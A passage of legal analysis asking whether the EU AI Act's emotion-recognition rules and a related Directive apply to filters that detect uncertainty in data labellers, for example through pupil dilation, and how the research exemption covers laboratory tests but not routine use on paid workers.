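The entry for confidence and effort is unsettled because the AI Act's examples of emotions include neither. Being unsure is arguably a judgement about one's own answer rather than a feeling, but a decoder that detected uncertainty through unease would be harder to defend on that ground. The Directive's phrase "psychological state" seems broad enough to include both.

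Whether the AI Act applies could also depend on the method of analysis, because the Act covers only AI systems. A trained classifier would almost certainly count as one, but a fixed rule such as "flag the label if the pupil widens by more than 10%" may not. The Directive does not make this distinction, because it applies to automated monitoring of any kind.

Laboratory studies have more freedom because the AI Act excludes some research, testing and development. The exclusion can apply even to practices that the Act otherwise bans, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Researchers could probably record consenting volunteers to find out whether a filter works. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. A company that regularly used the filter on paid workers would therefore have difficulty relying on it, even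 by arguing that all its labelling is part of developing an AI model. The long trials needed to measure deterrence or countermeasures among working annotators would also be legally riskier than a short laboratory experiment.
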